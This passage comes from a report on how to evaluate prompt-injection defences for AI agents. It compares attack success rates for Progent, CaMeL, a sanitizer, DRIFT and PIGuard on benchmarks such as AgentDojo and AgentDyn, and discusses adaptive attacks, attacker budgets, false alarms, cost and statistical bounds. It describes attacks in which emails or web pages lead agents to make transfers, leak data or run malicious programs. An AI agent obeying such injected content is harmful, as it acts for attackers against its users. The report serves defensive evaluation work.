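| Domain | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
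| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks on this agent, and the adaptive attack did no better overall. But with Progent, the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The run can't show that Progent withstands adaptive attackers in general, because the adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. The office results don't test Progent, because no attack succeeded there even without it. The numbers are also small. On banking, successful attacks rose from 4 to 8 of 216 attempts, and on Slack they fell from 13 to 5 of 120.

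The three repetitions gave similar results, but they used the same tasks and attacks each time, so they don't show whether the result would hold on other tasks. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also say that their work is not peer-reviewed and guides their company's own security product.

Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack on a GPT-4o mini agent succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, which also limits the agent to a plan but uses a language model for some of its checks. Both rates are well below PIGuard's 28%. This also supports putting restrictions outside the model, but an attacker with more than six rounds might do better.

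### Guarantees and measured rates

The sanitizer and CaMeL both had a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the sanitizer's result covers only the attacks that were tested. CaMeL's design also supports a claim about untested attacks. If the interpreter has no bugs, the data is labeled correctly, and the policy forbids transfers to account numbers from emails, then no email can supply the account number for a transfer, no matter how skilled the attacker is or how many emails they send.

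The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system may treat that text as trusted, and a loose policy can allow a transfer it should block. Untrusted Content Masking similarly depends on correct labels for every web page. A guarantee also covers only certain harms. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways information can leak despite its checks, and they don't claim to prevent an attacker from making a summary misleading.

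The two kinds of claim therefore need different tests. Testers should try the strongest attacks they can find against a sanitizer and estimate how often those attacks succeed. For CaMeL, they should look for bugs, wrong labels and loose policies, because any one of these can leave an action unprotected even when the benchmark score is high.

A guarantee can also make a system too restrictive to be useful. On AgentDyn's 60 tasks, all of which require the agent to revise its plan, CaMeL let no attack through but completed no tasks. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 7%, compared with 53% for the undefended agent. The task set is extreme by design, since real work also includes many predictable tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which may have disadvantaged designs that rely on approval.

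### What a credible test reports

#### The attacker's knowledge and budget

Researchers should report what the attacker knew about the defence and how many attempts they had. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%. The actual rates are lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so a developer can't work out from the one-attempt rate how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

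People usually find an attack that works if they make enough attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, though some models were much harder to attack than others.

Papers should also report results separately for each attacker goal. An agent tricked into sending a harmless email does far less damage than one tricked into running a malicious program, but both count equally in an average.

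#### Usefulness, false alarms and cost

Evaluators should compare benign utility with and without the defence, using the same tasks and the same model. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also recommends checking that a defence hasn't damaged the model's general abilities. If an agent asks for approval, evaluators should count the requests, since a system can avoid many attacks by leaving every decision to the user.

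False positive rates need to be measured on real traffic. The sanitizer had no false positives on AgentDojo, but that benchmark contains few of the harmless instructions that plumbers and websites routinely give. A company could run a new defence on its ordinary traffic without letting it block anything, and check what it would have changed.

Cost includes delay as well as computing. On two AgentDojo domains, attack tests took 3,348 seconds with the sanitizer and 8,417 with CaMeL.

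#### Each stage and the whole chain

The firewall study shows why tests should cover each stage separately as well as the full chain. On AgentDojo, adding the minimizer to the sanitizer left attack success at zero but lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by about 16 percentage points. The minimizer may still be worth adding, because the team ran its harder attacks against the sanitizer without it. It might have stopped some of the 30% that got through, particularly those meant to steal data.

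#### Uncertainty

A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, as the calculation for SPILLWAY showed. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the same method gives the 95% upper limit *p*:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

After zero successes in 100 trials, an attack's true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would succeed about 30 times. For larger numbers of trials, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

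*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports zero leaks in 15,000 attacks on a system that used ordinary code to check the model's answers before the user saw them. The same calculation puts the upper limit on the leak rate at about 0.02%. But the attacks weren't independent, because they all came from one automated attacker that learned from its earlier attempts. A different attacker might also do better. Similarly, a hundred rewordings of one instruction in the plumber's email may be closer to one trial than to a hundred.
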